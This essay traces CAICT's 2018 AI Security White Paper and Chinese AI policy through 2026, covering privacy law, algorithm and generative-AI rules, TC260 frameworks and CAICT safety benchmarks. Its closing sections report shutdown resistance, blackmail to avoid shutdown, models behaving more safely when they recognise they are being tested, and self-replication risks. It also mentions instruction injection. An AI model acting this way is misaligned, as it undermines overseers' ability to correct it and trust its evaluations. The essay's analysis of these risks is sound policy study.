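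On jobs, the white paper recommended training for current workers and better retraining for those who lose their jobs. It proposed that universities and vocational schools gradually cut, or even abolish, places on courses for work that AI could replace, to prevent "graduation into unemployment". Officials would have to predict which jobs AI will take several years before students graduate, and the white paper offered no method for doing this. It also proposed no income support or other aid for people whom retraining does not help, although it listed structural unemployment as a security risk.

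The same recommendation includes more ambitious proposals for addressing the shortage of AI specialists. Besides new degree courses and company laboratories, the White Paper proposed hiring leading foreign researchers, opening research centres abroad to employ local talent, and buying foreign companies to obtain their teams. Some foreign governments would have seen this recruitment abroad as a risk to their own security, and it fits poorly with the next recommendation's call for international cooperation.

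### Restraint and promotion

The team gave promotion more weight than restraint. It made faster innovation in technology and applications the "main line" of the work at the start of part V, with law and ethics as a safeguard. Even the recommendation on supervision asks the government to give new technology and industries room to mature. This is defensible if immature products are the main danger, as the team believed, but it gives a regulator little help in deciding when to stop something.

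The same belief may explain why the AI Security White Paper recommends moving from specialised towards general intelligence. The recommendation comes at the end of a sentence about fixing black boxes, discrimination and poor robustness, so general intelligence seems meant to help fix these flaws. The white paper suggests international research on brain-like learning and on transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to another. A driverless car that has never seen snow may fail in a blizzard, and a system with broader knowledge might cope. But a more general system can also help a criminal with more kinds of crime. By the white paper's own reasoning, progress towards general intelligence should therefore reduce the risk from immature technology but increase the risk from malicious use.

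In practice, promoting the use of AI seems to have come first. CAICT conceded in 2019 that China had concentrated on using AI for security, while research and tools to prevent AI's own data risks lagged. Zeng (2021) offers a possible reason in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, arguing that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. If so, "security" in a policy document may be used to justify building more AI as often as to justify caution. CAICT was not the central government, but its framework fits Zeng's argument well because it counts the spread of AI in policing as part of AI security.

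The conflict is sharpest in the last recommendation, on public education. When criminals use AI, for instance to make an online scam more convincing, the White Paper recommended that the authorities publicise the causes and teach people to protect themselves. When an AI product such as a driverless car or a robot causes an accident, it recommended that they guide public opinion, reduce "social anxiety" and keep a relaxed environment for the industry. Some of this is reasonable, since one widely reported crash can frighten people away from a technology that is safer than what it replaces, but public alarm is also one of the few pressures on a company to fix a dangerous product.

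## How Chinese AI policy compares, 2019 to 2026

Several proposals in CAICT's 2018 AI Security White Paper later became Chinese policy. A match is evidence of foresight only if nobody had already planned the policy when CAICT wrote. It is evidence of influence only if a document connects the policy to the white paper, since both could have followed an earlier text, which would often be the State Council's 2017 plan.

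### A privacy law already on the schedule

The closest match is the Personal Information Protection Law, which CAICT requested by name. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's national legislature, adopted it on 20 August 2021, and it took effect that November. Like CAICT's proposal, the law defines personal information, gives people rights over their data and sets out the duties of those who process it.

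The proposal does not meet the test for foresight because the white paper is dated 18 September 2018, eleven days after the Standing Committee released its five-year legislative plan. USITO's *NPC Releases Five-Year Legislation Plan* lists the privacy law in the plan's first category, together with a Data Security Law. That category held 69 projects, according to NPC Observer's *NPC Calendar* (2018). NPC Observer's *Analysis of 13th NPCSC Legislative Plan Pt. 2* (2020) describes these as relatively ripe projects that the Standing Committee should "in principle" complete by March 2023. CAICT may have written its recommendation before the plan came out, but the project was hardly a secret in Beijing. CGTN's *China to review draft law on personal information protection* (2020) reports that the legislature's legal staff and the office of the Party's cyberspace commission began research and drafting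 in 2018.

CAICT's influence is harder to rule out. In March 2019, the legislature's spokesperson, Zhang Yesui, described China's privacy rules as "quite scattered", a complaint CAICT also made. But CGTN's *China to legislate on personal information protection, AI* doesn't connect Zhang's remark to CAICT, and anyone who had read the existing laws could have made it. The law's resemblance to the European GDPR is also weak evidence of that influence. Like the GDPR, the law covers foreign companies that analyse the behaviour of people within its territory, but CAICT observed in 2019 that India, Brazil and California were imitating the GDPR too.

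The law also has a section on how state bodies handle personal information, whereas CAICT's recommendations dealt mainly with companies. The institute's experts may well have helped the drafters in some other way, but that would be the institute's influence rather than the white paper's.

Zhang also said that the five-year plan included laws related to AI, such as the privacy law, the data law and a revision of the law on scientific progress. NPC Observer's *Legislation* records that the legislature finished all three within its term. However, none is a general law on AI.

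### 2019 to 2022

The white paper's influence is easiest to prove within CAICT. CAICT's data security white paper of August 2019 cites it by name and reuses its three dimensions, with "governance" in place of "management". The 2019 paper also sorts the risks better than the 2018 list, which often failed to separate attacks on AI systems from harm that people do with them. It distinguishes data problems that affect AI systems, such as poisoned training data, from those that AI applications cause, such as deepfakes. A third group contains older disputes that AI makes worse, including who owns data and whether it may leave the country.

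In December 2020 CAICT turned to what companies should do. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *人工智能安全框架（2020年）*, wrote a security framework together with Baidu, Tencent, 360 and others, under the guidance of MIIT's cybersecurity bureau. They adapted a five-step model of ordinary network security by the American analyst Robert M. Lee:

- A company first builds protection into the design, for instance by making a self-driving car return control to the driver in danger.
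- It then adds outside defences, such as a detector for adversarial examples.
- A specialist team watches the running system and responds to incidents.
- The team collects intelligence about new threats.
- Finally, the company "counterattacks", which here means tracing the attackers and taking legal action.

Wei and colleagues conceded that existing technology could support only the first two steps. They concentrated on faults in AI systems and left malicious uses of AI to the law. The framework is therefore much more usable for engineers than the 2018 paper, but it is little help with unemployment or political stability.

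CAICT's vocabulary changed again in July 2021, when its *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, written with JD Explore Academy, made trustworthiness the goal. The preface cites Xi Jinping's remarks at a Politburo study session in October 2018, a month after the AI Security White Paper. A statement by Xi carried far more authority than an institute's earlier report.

CAICT's proposal for AI security standards was also one of several. CESI's white paper on standards came before it, and TC260 published a white paper on AI security standards in 2019. In August 2020, five government bodies issued a guide to national AI standards. According to Wei and colleagues, its security branch covered data and models, systems, management, testing and products.

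CAICT had added recommendation algorithms to the State Council's list of areas for early supervision. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), later issued the Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services with three other agencies. Under the provisions, which took effect in March 2022, platforms must let users turn off personalised recommendations, and services that can sway public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the CAC.

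This is probably CAICT's best claim to foresight, although it did not discover the problem. Wei and colleagues note that the E-Commerce Law already regulated recommendation algorithms in advertising, and the Standing Committee had adopted that law on 31 August 2018, more than two weeks before the white paper. CAICT saw that regulation should go further than shopping.

Synthetic media developed faster than the 2018 framework. Under rules in force from January 2020, services that used deep learning to make online audio or video had to label it, assess its security and set up ways to refute rumours. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis in Internet Information Services extended these controls to generated text and virtual scenes in January 2023. CAICT had discussed deepfakes at length in August 2019, in response to fake videos that were already circulating.

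### 2023 to 2026

In response to ChatGPT, seven agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures make providers responsible for what their services generate and require them to use lawful sources of training data. They exempt systems that are not offered to the public in China, so a company can develop a powerful model internally without being subject to them.

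CAICT's 2018 white paper mentioned the content of smart products, but it did not predict that a single program would write essays, computer code and political commentary on request. In a 2024 report with Alibaba Cloud and more than thirty other organisations, *大模型安全研究报告*, CAICT listed newer dangers, including hallucination, in which a model produces fluent but false statements, and instruction injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that a model reads. Like the 2018 paper, the report paired the risks of AI with its uses for security.

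TC260 published the main official list of AI risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The introduction presents the framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this version as a joint effort by TC260, China's computer emergency response centre, laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The framework's English title translates *anquan* as "safety".

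The new version kept the four-part structure of principles, risks, technical measures and guidelines but added risk grading, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes the change as a move from a static list of risks to governance over a system's whole life cycle. CAICT's 2020 framework had already mapped risks onto eight stages of a system's life, from the first idea to disposal. But that framework took the stages from an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) project, so a common source could again explain the similarity.

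TC260's framework is non-binding guidance. Binding rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, so Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* slightly overstates its case when it argues that the CAC has not hurried to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. The agencies also still compete with one another. CAICT reports that MIIT's own AI standards committee published a guide to safety standards in July 2025.

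The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT, rather than a new regulator. It gives foreign researchers a point of contact, which fits the 2018 white paper's call for more international exchange, although CAICT had also wanted regular dialogue between governments.

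The closest parallel to the white paper in a statute is the article on AI that the Standing Committee added to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. The article supports research, computing infrastructure and ethical norms, calls for risk monitoring, assessment and supervision, and supports the use of AI to improve cybersecurity. CAICT's definition of AI security had also combined managing AI's risks with using AI for security, but the State Council had done so first. The article has been in force since January 2026 and places no specific duty on any company.

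The 2017 plan called for an initial body of AI law by 2025. By then, China had many rules on particular services but no general AI law.

### How security assessment became compulsory

Of the white paper's proposals, security assessment can be traced furthest. The 2017 plan had called for it before the white paper did, and from December 2017 CAC rules required a security assessment when online news services adopted new technologies that could influence public opinion.

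The compulsory system grew out of those controls on information. In November 2018, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security required assessments from internet services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", such as forums and short-video platforms. Operators could do the assessment themselves or hire a third party, but had to give the authorities a report. The rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media applied the same criterion, as did Article 17 of the 2023 generative AI measures, so a chatbot for the general public normally needs an assessment and an algorithm filing.

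Whether the rule applies therefore depends on a service's possible effect on the public, not on the capability of its model. The rule covers a chatbot with modest abilities and millions of users, but not a far more capable model kept inside a laboratory. This test is sensible for finding services that spread information, but poor at finding systems that could cause harm before release.

TC260 supplied the passing scores that the 2018 proposal lacked. Its Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service, from February 2024, require a provider to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a manual check of at least 1,000 of them, 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should. Without the last limit, a model that refused everything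 would look safe. Many of the risks these questions test for concern political content, discrimination and privacy, so a pass does not show that a model can withstand a skilled hacker.

CAICT's own tests are closer to what it proposed in 2018. It launched an AI safety benchmark with an industry alliance in April 2024. By January 2026, CAICT was reporting that the benchmark had more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods, and that more than 30 organisations had taken part. The benchmark includes a separate set of over 15,000 items for models that write software. These items cover nine programming languages and 13 kinds of attack, including attempts to persuade a model to write malicious code.

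ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports the results of a July 2025 test of coding models. CAICT tested 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek.

| Risk grade | Models | Share of the 15 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Controllable | 1 | 7% |
| Low | 3 | 20% |
| Medium | 9 | 60% |
| High | 2 | 13% |

Eleven of the 15 models received a medium- or high-risk grade, a poor result for companies among the best in China, though the grades are not failure rates. Two of the models were graded high-risk. Buyers need to know which two, but ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymised most of its reported results.

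In another test, CAICT and Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model. The reasoning is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, so a filter that checks only the answer can miss such content. ChinAI also relays a finding that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attacks designed to induce such output. The rate therefore tripled, but without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether it rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

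CAICT reported hallucination rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media. It did not describe the questions in that report, and harder questions would raise both rates. The figures are decent evidence that hallucination was common, but they cannot show whether a particular model is safe enough for a hospital.

CAICT acknowledges that methods for identifying and testing AI risks are seriously inadequate, and that results from different institutions are hard to compare because there are no agreed data sets or measures. Those were among the things it had set out to build in 2018.

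CAICT invited companies to register models and products for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. According to ChinAI, the programme also covers AI smartphones and automated security agents. Registration is voluntary, so a company with a weak model can avoid the tests. CAICT gained the testing business that its proposal seemed likely to create, but the internet regulator and the police imposed the duty to assess public services.

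### Old categories and new risks

Most of the risks in the 2018 white paper also appear in TC260's framework, though often under different names. The comparison below uses version 2.0, from 2025, which develops the categories of version 1.0.

| White paper, 2018 | TC260, 2025 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Flaws in AI systems; attacks on networks | Separates weaknesses in AI from attacks that use it |
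| Data | Data security | Adds unlawful collection and poor labelling |
| Algorithms | Model and algorithm security | Adds hallucination |
| Information | Content and cognitive risks | Adds large-scale generation |
| Societal | Social and ethical risks | Adds emotional dependence on AI |
| National | Spread across several headings | Drops military AI as a category |
| No heading | Loss of human control | New |
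| No heading | Help with weapons of mass destruction | New |

TC260 divides these risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its application, and wider effects on society. This resembles CAICT's 2019 division of data risks into those AI faces, causes and aggravates, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish a link. TC260 also treats a foreign cut-off of chips or software as a supply-chain risk. In 2018, CAICT discussed that danger in its recommendations but didn't include it in its list of risks.

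The white paper's list of six security applications has no counterpart among the four parts of TC260's framework. Censorship and opinion monitoring continue, but the framework does not present them as one of the main dimensions of AI security, as the white paper did. That makes the framework easier to compare with foreign ones, and perhaps easier to promote abroad.

In 2018, CAICT's team worried about armies building intelligent weapons, whereas TC260 was later concerned that AI could give people the knowledge to make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. This second danger comes from ordinary users of a general model, and it grows when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment found more concern about the abuse of open-source models in version 2.0 of TC260's framework, which is notable because Chinese companies release many of the strongest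 ones.

Loss of control became a concern more gradually. TC260's 2019 white paper warned that algorithms might improve themselves. In 2020 Wei and colleagues wrote of applications going out of control (失控) and wanted AI functions to remain under a human operator's control at all times. One of their examples was a designer who gives an algorithm the wrong objective, so that it harms its surroundings while carrying out the task. Alignment researchers worry about a similar problem, though Wei and colleagues treated it as a design error and not as a system resisting correction.

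By February 2024, TC260 was telling providers in its generative AI requirements to be careful with systems that might deceive people or copy or modify themselves. In version 1.0 of the framework that September, TC260 included the possibility that a future AI would acquire resources, replicate itself and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles, within seven years of CAICT's list, which had no heading for that risk. The framework is official guidance, however, and still can't stop a company from training a model.

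CAICT now discusses in detail how AI models may resist being shut down. Its January 2026 report cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs to avoid being shut down. These situations were artificial, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would do such things in ordinary use. The report names four earlier CAICT reports as its foundations, but the 2018 white paper is not among them.

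Another study in the report found that some advanced models behave more safely when they recognise that they are being tested. This is more troubling for the policy of security assessment, because such a model could pass and then behave less safely with the public, and adding more test questions would not solve the problem. CAICT suggests disguising tests as routine work, confusing the model about whether it is in training or in use, and monitoring its reasoning as well as its answers.
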